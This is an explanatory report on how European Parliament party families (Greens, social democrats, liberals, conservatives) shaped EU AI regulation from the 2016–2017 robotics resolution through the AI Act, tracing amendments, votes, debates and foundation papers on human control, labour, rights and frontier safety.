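# How European party families shaped the priorities of EU AI regulation, 2016–2024

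## The party families and how they can influence an EU law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sets common rules for AI systems sold or used in the EU's 27 member states. The European Parliament, which voters in those states elect every five years, began asking for rules on robots and AI in 2016, and eight years of resolutions, drafts and negotiations followed. Members of the Parliament sit by political outlook rather than by country, and political scientists call a set of national parties with a shared outlook a party family. The families that did most of the work on AI were the Greens, the social democrats, the liberals, and the Christian democrats and conservatives. How much of what they wanted became law depended partly on how many seats they held and partly on where in the procedure they could act.

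### The groups in Parliament

In Parliament, a party family forms a political group. The rules of procedure of the European Parliament (2021) require a group to have at least 23 members from a quarter of the member states, and no member may belong to two groups. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) are the social democratic group, Renew Europe (called ALDE until 2019) is the liberal group, and Greens/EFA combines Green and regionalist parties.

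The term "conservatives" covers two groups. The European People's Party group (EPP) brings together Christian democrats and the centre-right, with Germany's CDU and Spain's PP as its largest parties. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) sit to its right, and their most influential parties are Italy's Fratelli d'Italia and Poland's PiS. The two were part of a joint group until it split in 2009, according to *Cohesion and Coalition Formation in the European Parliament* (2016).

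The Left sits at the far left of the chamber. Identity and Democracy was the far-right group, to the right of the ECR, in the 2019–2024 term. In 2024, Patriots for Europe (PfE) replaced it, and Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) formed around Germany's AfD.

The July 2024 seats below are the official count of the European Parliament (2024), and the December 2026 seats come from Müller (2026), *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)*. The last two columns give the average expert rating of each group's member parties, which Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas (2026) calculated in *Analysing political dynamics in the new European Parliament*. A higher score means further right in one column and more favourable to European integration in the other.

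| Group | Seats, July 2024 | Seats, December 2026 | Left–right | European integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 46 | 45 | 1.94 | 5.87 |
| Greens/EFA | 53 | 53 | 2.81 | 8.63 |
| S&D | 136 | 135 | 3.82 | 9.21 |
| Renew | 77 | 78 | 5.78 | 8.73 |
| EPP | 188 | 185 | 6.50 | 8.84 |
| ECR | 78 | 84 | 8.21 | 4.73 |
| PfE | 84 | 86 | 8.47 | 3.32 |
| ESN | 25 | 27 | 9.14 | 2.89 |

The two conservative groups differ much more on European integration than on left-right issues. An ECR member may therefore vote against a rule in a law like the AI Act simply because it is an EU rule.

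The 2019 election produced the Parliament that dealt with the AI Act. The EPP won 182 seats and the S&D 154, which left the two without a joint majority for the first time in years, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The 9th European legislature, a new political landscape*. Renew, with 108 seats, and the Greens, with 74, benefited most from this.

Today the EPP can reach a majority, 361 of 720 votes, in two ways. It has 398 votes with the S&D and Renew, and 382 with the three groups to its right. It has used the majority to its right, notably in November 2025 on a law about companies' sustainability duties. On 25 November 2026 the S&D and Renew broke off their coalition talks with the EPP after it had again sided with the far right, according to Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026).

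### From a resolution to a law

Parliament cannot table a draft law itself. It can adopt an own-initiative resolution, which L24's *Understanding Parliament to the letter* describes as a way to raise awareness or state an opinion. If a majority of all members backs it, the resolution can also formally ask the Commission, the EU's executive, for a proposal. The Commission may refuse but must give reasons. Members of a party family can use these resolutions to state what they want years before anyone has to make trade-offs, so early resolutions are much better evidence of the family's concerns than of its priorities.

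The Commission then writes the draft, which is usually the source of most of the wording in the final law. Each government nominates one commissioner, and Parliament votes on the whole team. *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a study by the Swedish research institute Sieps, lists the vote approving the present team as 370 to 282, with 36 abstentions. The treaties oblige commissioners to act independently, but they are also party politicians. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, came from the CDU, and Margrethe Vestager, who oversaw digital policy, came from a Danish liberal party.

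The groups in Parliament have their best chance to shape the draft in committee. *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, the European Parliament's own guide, explains that the committee's coordinators, one for each group, decide which group gets the file. That group names the rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's text and represents it in later talks. Every other group can appoint a shadow rapporteur, who collects the group's amendments and negotiates for it. EU Reporter notes that coordinators also rally their members before important votes. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, a social democrat and a liberal, so the EPP, the largest group, worked on it through shadow rapporteurs.

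Any member can table amendments, and each amendment names its signatories. On a contested law there can be thousands. The rapporteurs and shadows merge them into compromise amendments, in which one group drops a demand in return for wording it wants elsewhere. The committee votes on the result.

Often the committee announces to the plenary, the full chamber, that it will start negotiating, and a tenth of all members can force a vote on that decision. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 187 such committee mandates in the 2019–2024 term. Members challenged 20 of them and failed each time. For the AI Act, the plenary instead voted on the text itself on 14 June 2023 (European Sources Online), and groups could reopen points that their negotiators had settled in committee.

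Parliament shares the power to legislate with the Council, where one minister from each government sits. The Council adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022. Party families are present in the Council too, since nearly every government belongs to one or more of them, but they are much harder to distinguish there. From late 2021, for example, Germany's government combined social democrats, Greens and liberals, so three families shared one vote. Ministers also defend national industries and police forces, whatever their party. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for all the others, and in the second half of 2023 that was Spain, which had a socialist-led government.

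The two sides then meet in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that the Commission also attends. According to Del Monte, the rapporteur leads for Parliament, the committee chair or a vice-chair presides over the team, and each willing group sends a shadow. The negotiators work from a "four-column" document, with one column for each institution's position and a last one for the compromise. Staff settle many of the technical points in separate meetings. The Commission's formal job is to help the other two agree, although one expert whom Del Monte cites argued in 2020 that it often defends its own draft. A group with a shadow in the trilogue can insist on a particular sentence or threaten to withdraw its votes.

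Negotiators held 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019–2024 term and reached a deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. Once there is a deal, a party family can do little except vote for or against it. Members may still table amendments, but any that passes reopens the talks with the Council, so Parliament adopts most deals nearly unchanged. It approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46, and the Council did so on 21 May.

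### Party foundations

Outside Parliament, national parties of one family also form a European political party, such as the Party of European Socialists. The EU has had twelve such parties since September 2024, according to EPFO's *Cheat sheet on European political parties*. A European political foundation is a think tank affiliated with one of these parties. The Martens Centre belongs to the EPP, the Foundation for European Progressive Studies to the social democrats, the European Liberal Forum to the liberals, the Green European Foundation to the Greens and New Direction to the ECR's party.

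Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2025/2445* (2025), a foundation's task is to support its party's aims by analysing policy, running studies and conferences, and bringing together national foundations and academics. It must raise only 5% of its funding itself and can get the rest from the EU budget, but it may not finance parties or candidates.

A foundation has no committee seat and cannot table amendments. Its reports can explain why a party family thought as it did, often at greater length than an amendment allows, and more freely because they don't need a majority. For the same reason, they don't commit the family's parliamentary group to anything.

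### The AI Act and four kinds of concern

The AI Act treats AI differently according to its use. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) mentions certain forms of manipulation, social scoring and some biometric identification. Chapter III covers high-risk AI, which means systems in listed sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and safety parts of regulated products. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of data and provide for human oversight. Under Article 50, people must be told when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing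 operations. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a 2026 amendment called the AI Omnibus raised the number of bans from eight to ten. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Four concerns recur in what the party families wrote about AI between 2016 and 2024, and they relate to different parts of this structure. Human control means that a person can understand, override or stop a system. For example, high-risk systems must be designed so that an overseer can interrupt them. Labour concerns are about jobs, working conditions and power at work, and they explain why software that sorts job applicants is on the high-risk list. Rights concerns cover privacy, equal treatment and other fundamental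 rights, and the best-known case is the dispute over live facial recognition in public places. Frontier safety is about severe harm from the most capable models, including help with mass-casualty weapons and loss of control. The Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is an example.

Human control and frontier safety are easy to confuse because both concern control of AI systems. A rule that a recruiter must be able to overrule a ranking of applicants assumes that the recruiter can do so. Frontier safety concerns loss of control, where nobody can direct, correct or stop the system any longer. A resolution that calls for human control of machines is therefore not, on its own, evidence of interest in frontier safety. Other texts fit two headings. For example, an oversight duty for hiring software is as much a labour demand as a demand for human control.

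### How to trace influence, and where the trace gives out

The basic method is to compare the Commission's draft, the signed amendment, the text that Parliament adopted and the final law. For example, the 2021 draft had no duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Parliament's text of June 2023 imposed this duty on nearly all organisations that use high-risk systems, and the final law keeps it mainly for public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some credit and insurance decisions. Parliament plainly won a narrower version of the duty it wanted. To attribute that result to a party family, one has to check the committee amendments to see who asked for the duty, how early, and whether rival groups asked for the same.

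A change to an EU law is hard to trace to one party family because several have often proposed it. Compromise amendments make this harder by combining many proposals into one text without the individual signatures. A member of the European Parliament who signs an amendment may also have taken it from a trade association or a campaign group.

Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, used computational methods to look for links between lobby groups and members of the Parliament. They gathered lobby groups' position papers, plenary speeches and nearly 105,000 amendments from the 2014–2019 term, and used language models to summarize the texts as short statements of position. They then scored how similar each member's statements were to each lobby's. Because they had no list of true links, they checked the scores against retweets and declared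 meetings. The amendment-based method ranked a pair that had met above one that had not about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a crude baseline that multiplied the number of amendments a member had tabled by the number of position papers a lobby had written reached 72%. The broad pattern that Suresh and colleagues drew from the speeches is more convincing: social and environmental lobbies matched the left-leaning groups, while technology, agriculture and pharmaceutical lobbies matched the right-leaning ones. But the parties' ideologies would lead us to expect roughly this pattern even without any lobbying. They acknowledge that a match means views are probably similar but does not prove influence. They also left out individual companies, so the results don't cover the large AI developers' own lobbying.

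Votes are the other main evidence, but groups do not vote as blocs. In a study for the Greek institute ELIAMEP and the Jacques Delors Institute, Papakostas and colleagues analysed 221 roll-call votes, which record each member's choice by name, from the first year of the present Parliament. They scored a vote in favour as +1, a vote against as −1 and an abstention or absence as 0, then calculated the distance between groups on a scale from 0 to 10. The EPP was 1.38 from Renew, 2.40 from the S&D, 3.00 from the ECR and 3.45 from the Greens.

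The S&D was the most cohesive group, followed closely by the EPP and Renew. National parties in the ECR and PfE strayed much further from their group's line. It is therefore fairly safe to write that "the social democrats voted for it", but the same claim about the ECR needs checking against individual votes. The groups' voting distances also correlated more strongly with their views on European integration (0.82) than with their left–right positions (0.56).

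These numbers warrant caution because only 10 of the 221 votes concerned technology, all of them after the AI Act, and because counting an absence like an abstention makes a group with poor attendance look moderate. *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament* (Rosalino, Curado and Pinheiro, 2025) covers roll calls from the term that passed the Act. According to Papakostas and colleagues' summary, it found that alliances changed from issue to issue.

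A group that votes unanimously may also have been divided a month earlier. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, cited by Papakostas and colleagues, studied votes from 1999 to 2011 and found that the centrist groups voted more cohesively on laws agreed early in informal talks than on other laws. A final vote like the one on the AI Act, which had 523 in favour, therefore mostly shows support for a finished deal, and votes on single amendments are better evidence of what a family wanted.

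The influence of party families is hardest to trace in the trilogues. Del Monte notes that Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of negotiations. Negotiators have to report back to their committee, but a 2019 study found that they did not always do so and that some reports contained little. In 2018 an EU court ruled that Parliament must give specific reasons if it refuses a request for access to the four-column documents. Even a complete set of these documents would not show each group's influence, because the columns are labelled by institution, not by group. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, criticised the Council for failing to record systematically which governments had taken which position. For the last three days of talks on the AI Act, in December 2023, outsiders depend largely on leaks and on negotiators' later accounts, and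 negotiators have an interest in describing the outcome as their own group's success.

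## 2016–2017: the robotics resolution

The European Parliament's work on AI began with robotics. On 20 January 2015 its Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on legal questions raised by robotics and AI, with members from the committees on industry, the internal market and employment. Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, became rapporteur, and on 31 May 2016 she presented a draft resolution that asked the Commission to propose a law. It dealt mostly with driverless cars, drones, surgical robots and robots that care for old people. As is standard, it opened with recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give reasons, followed by numbered paragraphs containing the requests.

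### What Delvaux asked for

Delvaux's main subject was liability, or who pays when a robot causes harm. Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, a victim had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the link between them. A robot that learns from its own experience may cause harm without being defective. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, a page of collected parliamentary records, Delvaux first proposed strict liability as the general rule. The victim would only have to prove the damage and show that the robot's behaviour had caused it. Compulsory insurance would cover the cost, as it does for cars, and a fund would pay where no insurance did. A register of advanced robots would make each machine traceable.

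She wanted the Commission to study several options, including a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. As "electronic persons" they would have "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage they caused. Companies can already own money and be sued by people they harm. In the draft, a robot's fund could similarly take in investments, donations and payments for the robot's services.

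Delvaux also wanted an EU agency for robotics and AI, and a charter with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees and model licences for designers and users. She suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for taxes and social security contributions. She also said all member states should "seriously" consider a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)* records the wording of these passages because Dzhambazki, who negotiated for the ECR, tabled amendments to delete them.

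### Recital I and the survival of the species

In recital I, Delvaux wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She warned that if people did not prepare, this could threaten humanity's ability to control "its own creation" and perhaps to ensure "the survival of the species". This was the draft's only clear statement of concern about loss of control. Members tabled five amendments to the recital, all in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), the first batch of committee amendments.

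| Amendment | Signed by | Group | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas, Matthijs van Miltenburg | ALDE (liberals) | Delete the whole recital |
| 61 | Axel Voss | EPP | Keep the claim that AI could surpass humans within decades, and cut the threat to control and survival |
| 62 | Angel Dzhambazki | ECR | Keep the threat, but place it "at some future point" and call for close monitoring instead of preparation |
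| 63 | Notis Marias | ECR | Keep the threat, but say that AI could surpass humans only "to some degree" |
| 64 | Mady Delvaux | S&D | Keep the threat, but replace "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" |

Three of the five amendments would have kept the warning, but the committee's final text, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), reduces it to a single clause. That clause, now in recital Q, says that in the long term AI could surpass human intellectual capacity. The wording combines Voss's cut with Delvaux's longer time horizon. The committee did not publish who had conceded what, but the EPP was the largest group and the liberals wanted even less of the warning than Voss did. Delvaux had signed an amendment that kept the threat, so she either gave it up in the negotiation or lost the argument.

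None of the five amendments comes with a written reason, so the best guide to the liberals' reasons is their other amendments. The same three members also wanted to delete recital A, on Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and to replace a passage about humankind standing "on the threshold of an era" with one on fundamental rights and the rule of law. They also proposed a recital on the difficulty of ensuring non-discrimination, due process and transparency when machines learn from data, which the committee included as recital H. So their concern about AI was with harms they could already see.

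In the plenary debate, Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia, argued that it was wrong to think about robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* because robots were already helping people in daily life (European Parliament, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)*, 2017).

The committee also cut speculation about good outcomes. It deleted the draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, as Delvaux, Dzhambazki and Marias had each proposed, but kept the reference to Frankenstein.

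The ECR's position was unusual. Marias also proposed a recital that cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's objections to AI. But Dzhambazki wanted to keep the warning about human survival while opposing most of the means of acting on it. He tried to delete the agency, and he asked the Commission for an "in-depth analysis" where Delvaux had asked for a law. He apparently did not see a grave risk from AI as a reason for EU rules, as one might expect from a member of a group so sceptical of European integration.

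The cut was minor, because a recital imposes no obligations and none of the draft's main requests depended on this one. Parltrack lists no roll-call vote on recital Q, and no speaker in the plenary debate asked to restore the deleted half of the sentence. Two speakers from outside the four main families did mention the possibility of machines surpassing humans: Gilles Lebreton of the far-right ENF group, who expected it soon, and Laura Ferrara of the EFDD, the group that included Italy's Five Star Movement. Lidia Senra of the far-left GUE/NGL group objected even to the clause that remained. She wrote that people make AI, so it would serve the ruling classes like any other technology, and that politicians should decide how far to let it go.

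### Human control "at all times"

The committee did adopt a strong demand for human control. Paragraph 3 of Delvaux's report calls it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". The civil liberties committee had already asked for robots to obey humans and remain under their control. Michał Boni of the EPP drafted its opinion, which passed by 47 votes to none. The employment committee, whose rapporteur Ádám Kósa was also from the EPP, had asked for design processes that ensure human control and make a robot's actions reversible. The industry committee, with Kallas as rapporteur, supplied the opening sentence of paragraph 3, on complementing human abilities instead of replacing them.

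The rest of the report suggests what the members meant. It says that a human surgeon should always make the final decision on an operation, that advanced robots should carry a "black box" recording each action and the logic behind it, and that designers should build in "kill switches" and let users undo a robot's last actions. Delvaux added a paragraph requiring that people always be able to learn the reasons for an AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life.

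The Greens' clearest success was on automated decisions. Max Andersson, a Swedish member who negotiated for Greens/EFA, proposed a new recital in amendment 65. It said that algorithms increasingly influence the decisions of consumers, businesses, courts and public authorities, and that "safeguards and the possibility of human control and verification" must be part of the process. The committee adopted it word for word as recital R. Recital P also used Andersson's wording, on designing robots to preserve people's dignity, autonomy and self-determination. The group adopted a position paper on robotics in 2016, but these amendments are firmer evidence of its influence.

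Recital R resembles the human oversight duty that the AI Act later placed on high-risk systems, but many other texts came in between, so the resemblance does not prove influence. Both assume that people can still correct the machine, which recital I had put in doubt. The committee's text places the two recitals next to each other, with Andersson's complete and Delvaux's missing its second half. Parliament thus asked for control at all times but dropped the passage on how people might lose it.

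### What else changed in committee

Most of Delvaux's other requests became softer between May 2016 and January 2017, partly through her own amendments. She dropped strict liability as the rule and asked the Commission to evaluate two approaches first. Under strict liability, the victim proves damage and cause. Under "risk management", liability falls on whoever was best able to limit the risk. The draft had also said that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other people should bear. The committee reversed this, saying that the greater a robot's ability to learn, the greater the responsibility of whoever trained it. It added that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not with a robot.

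| Request | Draft, May 2016 | Committee, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Strict liability as the rule | Commission to evaluate two approaches | As in committee |
| Electronic persons | An option to study, with "rights and obligations" | An option "in the long run", with no mention of rights | As in committee |
| EU agency | Create one | Consider one | As in committee |
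| Register of advanced robots | General system | Only for categories that need it | As in committee |
| Company reporting on automation | Consider it | Dropped | Absent |
| Basic income | Consider it seriously | Include it in a debate on tax and social systems | Removed |
| Robot tax | Absent | Examine it | Removed |

Company reporting was dropped even though the employment committee had backed a similar idea. In an opinion passed by 36 votes to 7 with 9 abstentions, that committee asked the Commission to explore a system for reporting the use of robots and their share of a company's turnover, for tax and social security purposes. It also asked how far working hours could fall without loss of income. The legal affairs committee took a recital from the opinion on the risk of robotics concentrating wealth and influence in a few hands.

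Delvaux's draft pointed towards a robot tax by mentioning reporting for tax purposes, but it did not propose one. Eleftherios Synadinos, a non-attached Greek member elected on the list of the far-right party Golden Dawn, introduced the idea in amendment 25. He suggested examining a tax on robots' work, or a fee for using them, to fund support and retraining for workers who lost their jobs. The committee copied his text almost word for word into recital K. Social democrats then defended the idea and liberals attacked it.

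The committee adopted the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

### The debate on 15 February 2017

The European Parliament's record of the debate shows three separate disputes, over income and taxes, electronic persons, and whether it was time to legislate.

Some studies predicted massive job losses from robots and others expected new jobs to make up for them. Delvaux wanted Parliament to prepare for both, since nobody could tell which were right. If work became scarce, people would still need enough money for a decent life, so she asked for a rational debate, based on studies, about a universal income and how to finance it. Virginie Rozière, speaking for the Socialists and Democrats, cited Elon Musk's prediction two days earlier that some kind of universal income would become necessary. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian social democrat, wanted to share out the productivity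 gains from robots through a tax, whether it was called a robot tax or a machine tax. Heidi Hautala of the Greens supported the basic-income debate because she feared growing inequality and exclusion without it.

Speakers for the EPP and the liberals gave different reasons for refusing. Boni thought it the wrong moment for new taxes and preferred programmes to help workers through the transition. Kallas warned that a robot tax would "simply kill innovation" and drive engineers abroad, leaving Europeans to use robots built by others. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, rejected the belief that robots would take everyone's job and expected them to add more than €1 trillion to the European economy by 2025. The Czech EPP member Jiří Pospíšil argued more narrowly that basic income had nothing to do with civil law.

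Pospíšil's argument was the hardest for Delvaux to answer, because someone who shared her worry about jobs could still think that a text on liability was the wrong place for it. She replied that she was asking only for a discussion, and was surprised that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas already in books.

The dispute over electronic persons cut across the political groups. Marijana Petir of the EPP, Lebreton of the ENF and Arne Gericke of the ECR feared that robot makers would escape responsibility if the robots themselves became liable. Gericke compared the report to a pulp novel. José Bové, a French Green, wanted the phrase removed because the law had until then recognised only humans and groups of humans as persons. His colleague Jan Philipp Albrecht insisted that a natural or legal person must stand behind every decision by a robot. Kallas also objected, and Pospíšil argued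 from Roman law that natural and legal persons had been enough for two thousand years.

Regner replied to Gericke that companies also have legal personality, and asked whether he had really read the report. Delvaux pointed out that the text only asked the Commission to study the consequences of every option, and that legal personality was included to secure compensation for victims.

Both sides had some support in the text. The committee had written that responsibility must for now lie with a human, which should have reassured the critics. But it had also listed the option of limiting liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. Together with a legal status for robots, such a cap could have left victims with only what the fund held.

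Speaking for the ECR, Dzhambazki thought it was premature to request any law. He expected consumers to pay for the insurance and the agency, and complained that the report ignored the technological gap between central and peripheral member states. Albrecht disagreed. He said the danger of a hacker stopping a self-driving car on a motorway was already a problem, and that the Commission's reticence surprised him. He wanted compulsory impact assessments and firm inclusion of the precautionary principle, the rule that lawmakers may act against a serious risk before the science is certain. The EPP took a middle position. Boni preferred a code of conduct and existing laws, while Voss, who would later negotiate the AI Act for the EPP, told the chamber that Europe was waiting for regulation while other regions were already in the overtaking lane. Therese Comodini Cachia, the group's negotiator, recommended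 a vote in favour.

### The votes on 16 February 2017

Parliament removed basic income from the resolution by 328 votes to 286, according to *European Parliament*, an article in the Italian newspaper il manifesto. The article lists the EPP, ALDE and the ECR on one side, and the social democrats, GUE/NGL and others on the other. It mistakes Delvaux's report for a Commission document, so the count deserves a little caution, but the division matches the previous day's speeches.

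In October 2016 the liberals Schaake and van Miltenburg tabled amendment 38, arguing that work on the effects of automation could benefit from a European debate on "the desirability of a universal basic income". Kallas, who had signed most of their other amendments to the recitals, did not sign this one. The paragraph that Parliament cut four months later called for much the same debate. Evidently some liberals supported the idea, but too few to decide how the group voted.

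Members voted separately on recital K and rejected the robot tax too. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry, welcomed the rejection. Delvaux was disappointed that her colleagues had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market". Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reported that on Twitter she blamed a "coalition of the right", which is a fair description if it includes the liberals. The resolution still kept some of her labour proposals. It asked the Commission to monitor which jobs robots create and destroy, to study the effects on social security, and to support digital skills.

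The clause on electronic persons survived, although the debate had suggested it would not. Parltrack has a partial breakdown by country and group for two identical amendments, 8 and 13, which were almost certainly the proposals to delete it. The French and German Greens, the Polish and British ECR members and the French ENF members voted unanimously for deletion. Most social democrats voted against, though the Italians backed deletion by 17 to 4. The EPP split. All seven Czech members who voted backed deletion, as did the Germans by 16 to 12, but the Poles voted 20 to 1 to keep the clause and the French 13 to 1. In total, the EPP delegations in the breakdown cast 39 votes for deletion and 78 against, with 12 abstentions. The clause only asked the Commission to study the idea, so the 78 members who voted to keep it did not necessarily support personhood for robots.

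Parliament has published two totals for the vote on the whole resolution. Its press release that afternoon gave 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions (European Parliament, 2017). Agence Europe, il manifesto and Insurance Journal have the same figures, but journalists probably took them from the release. Parliament's own legislative database, in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), has 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The two sets add up to 604 and 609 members, and the abstentions differ by far too much for a one-digit copying error. The press release is more likely to be right because staff wrote it within hours of the vote, but only the roll-call list in the minutes could settle the matter. On either count, the resolution passed the threshold for a formal request to the Commission, which was then 376 of 751 members.

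The Greens/EFA group was among those satisfied. In a statement that day, *Robots and artificial intelligence*, it stressed open standards, legal access to the source code of AI programs, and the proposed agency.

### The Commission's answer

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had in effect given the Commission's answer the day before the vote. He praised the report and listed the laws that already applied to robots, including those on machinery, product safety and data protection. He added that the Commission was evaluating the product liability directive and had begun consulting in January on liability for autonomous systems. It would need wider consultation and an analysis of the consequences before drawing conclusions, "including on the possible legislative needs". He was more optimistic about jobs than Delvaux, citing a 2015 study by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute which found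 that companies that use many robots are less likely to move production to low-wage countries.

The Commission sent Parliament a formal reply in 2017. It never proposed the directive on robotics that Parliament had requested, and it made its first proposals on liability for AI only in 2022.

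## What group papers and party foundations said about AI

The party families first had a draft AI law to negotiate in April 2021. Before and during the negotiations, their political groups and foundations wrote about AI in position papers, press statements and studies. These documents do not bind the groups, which can drop a published priority a year later.

The papers also differ in length and format, so an omission is more telling in some than in others. The Socialists and Democrats published a list of about 60 points on AI, so a subject missing from it probably did not matter much to the group. The EPP's position of February 2020 is a press statement of a few paragraphs, so a subject could be missing from it for lack of space.

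### The Greens

The Digital Working Group of Greens/EFA, a small team of members, settled its position on robotics and AI on 22 November 2016, while the legal affairs committee was still working on Delvaux's draft. Felix Reda, a German Pirate Party member of the team who sat with the Greens, posted a summary of the group's ten recommendations the day before the plenary vote.

Reda (2017) summarised the working group's main worry as technology developing faster than public debate about it. The group wanted an informed European debate while there was still time to influence the technology, and wanted developers to assess the impact of robots and AI beforehand. It invoked the precautionary principle, which Greens had long applied to nuclear power. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who spoke in the 2017 debate, told the Green European Journal that these assessments should be mandatory and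 cover ethics, social effects and human rights.

On human control, the working group was firmest about weapons, saying that only a "well-trained human operator" should decide to harm or kill a person. For civilian robots, it wanted people to be able to intervene and a person to bear legal responsibility for any damage. It said manufacturers should not be able to escape liability through the small print of a user agreement.

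In its recommendations on rights, the working group said that people with implants or robotic prostheses should own the whole device and be free to change its inner workings, and that nobody should have to accept an implant to receive health or social care. It also rejected the idea of "data ownership", arguing that this would turn a fundamental right into something people could sell.

None of the ten recommendations dealt with jobs. This is surprising, because Greens spoke up for a debate on basic income that same week, and after the vote a Greens/EFA statement criticised the resolution as "very cautious" on jobs and social security. Albrecht did discuss jobs in his interview. He cited studies that expected a third of them to disappear by 2030 and eventually almost half, and he thought this might force a complete change in social systems. The dates in those forecasts have not held up well,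 but the forecasts explain why basic income came up so often.

Albrecht also came closest to describing loss of control. He worried that hackers could take over armed drones or release the brake of a moving car, and he compared machines that learn by themselves to children who "might do bad things" if nobody supervises them. He said the working group had started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which robots must protect and obey humans. "Losing control over robots would also mean losing control of our human values," he warned. His remedy was a responsible supervisor, but he did not discuss what would happen if a machine became too capable for anyone to supervise, the possibility raised in Delvaux's original recital I.

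The working group did not speak for all Greens. In autumn 2017 the Green European Journal asked people in or close to Green parties across Europe what their parties thought about robots and AI. The French Greens had no official position. Some members saw technology as a tool of the ruling class, and others thought it could serve the common good. The Austrian Greens' 64-page election manifesto did not mention the subject. The parties' proposals were almost all about money and work. The Finnish Greens wanted a basic income as a "national dividend" from technological progress, the Czech Greens wanted shorter working weeks and a tax on robots, and a small Hungarian party, Dialogue for Hungary, wanted a robot tax across Europe. The Belgian Greens also supported basic income but opposed taxing robots, and preferred to help small businesses profit from automation.

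The Green European Foundation invited Green politicians, scientists and industry representatives to a discussion of AI held in a Vienna café on 12 February 2018. In the foundation's *Green Salon Report* (2018), Sarah Nägele and her co-authors acknowledged that not all Greens had endorsed the working group's recommendations, and that "no political family has a coherent or well-established position in this area".

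The evening included the fullest discussion of advanced AI in any of the Greens' documents. Participants debated the "singularity", in which a machine would become more intelligent than humans, with drastic consequences. They disagreed about whether it was possible but agreed that robots were unlikely to take over the world soon. Some scientists thought people should consider whether they might one day have duties towards intelligent machines. Others replied that an algorithm would always be a tool that people could switch off and destroy. People worried about loss of control would question that assumption, but nobody seems to have pressed the point. The politicians took little part in the exchange, which the document attributes to their "more pragmatic and immediate concerns".

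They were much more active on regulation. Industry representatives argued that nobody could properly regulate a technology before it existed, and pointed to the industrial revolution. The politicians replied that AI would never be finished, so waiting for the finished product meant never regulating it. This was a good answer for general principles but is less convincing for detailed rules, since a rule written around one technique may not fit the next.

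The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, published mostly on rights and on the design of the AI Act. Its e-paper on the proposal, *Regulating AI*, came out of webinars with Asian and European experts and covered the risk-based approach and whether people can explain what an AI system does. In April 2021 the foundation interviewed Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights, who complained that the Commission's draft did not put fundamental rights "front and center". The foundation's feminist arm, the Gunda Werner Institute, published articles on the exemptions for security authorities and on the exploitation of people who work on AI.

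The foundation also had one link to research on advanced AI. One of its fellows, Ekaterina Venkina, interviewed Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, about building models that are safe for humans and the need for standards and oversight. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung lists the interview on its website, though she did it for a German news network. The interview shows that people in the foundation's circle knew about this work, but it is weak evidence of what Greens wanted from a law.

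### The social democrats

Social democrats wrote more about work than the other party families did. The S&D Group's November 2020 paper, *Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, lists the group's priorities for a temporary committee that Parliament had just set up to study AI. The group accepted that AI would raise productivity but worried that owners and shareholders would keep the gains. It wanted workers to share in them through better pay and conditions, "especially where such gains come at the expense of jobs". It also wanted employers and unions to help decide how companies use AI, and the law to forbid excessive surveillance and abusive personnel practices.

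In 2020 the group also revived the idea of a robot tax, which Parliament had refused even to examine in 2017. It wrote that an "AI tax" "could be used" to pay for social protection for workers whom AI had abruptly displaced, so it was keeping the idea under discussion more than demanding the tax.

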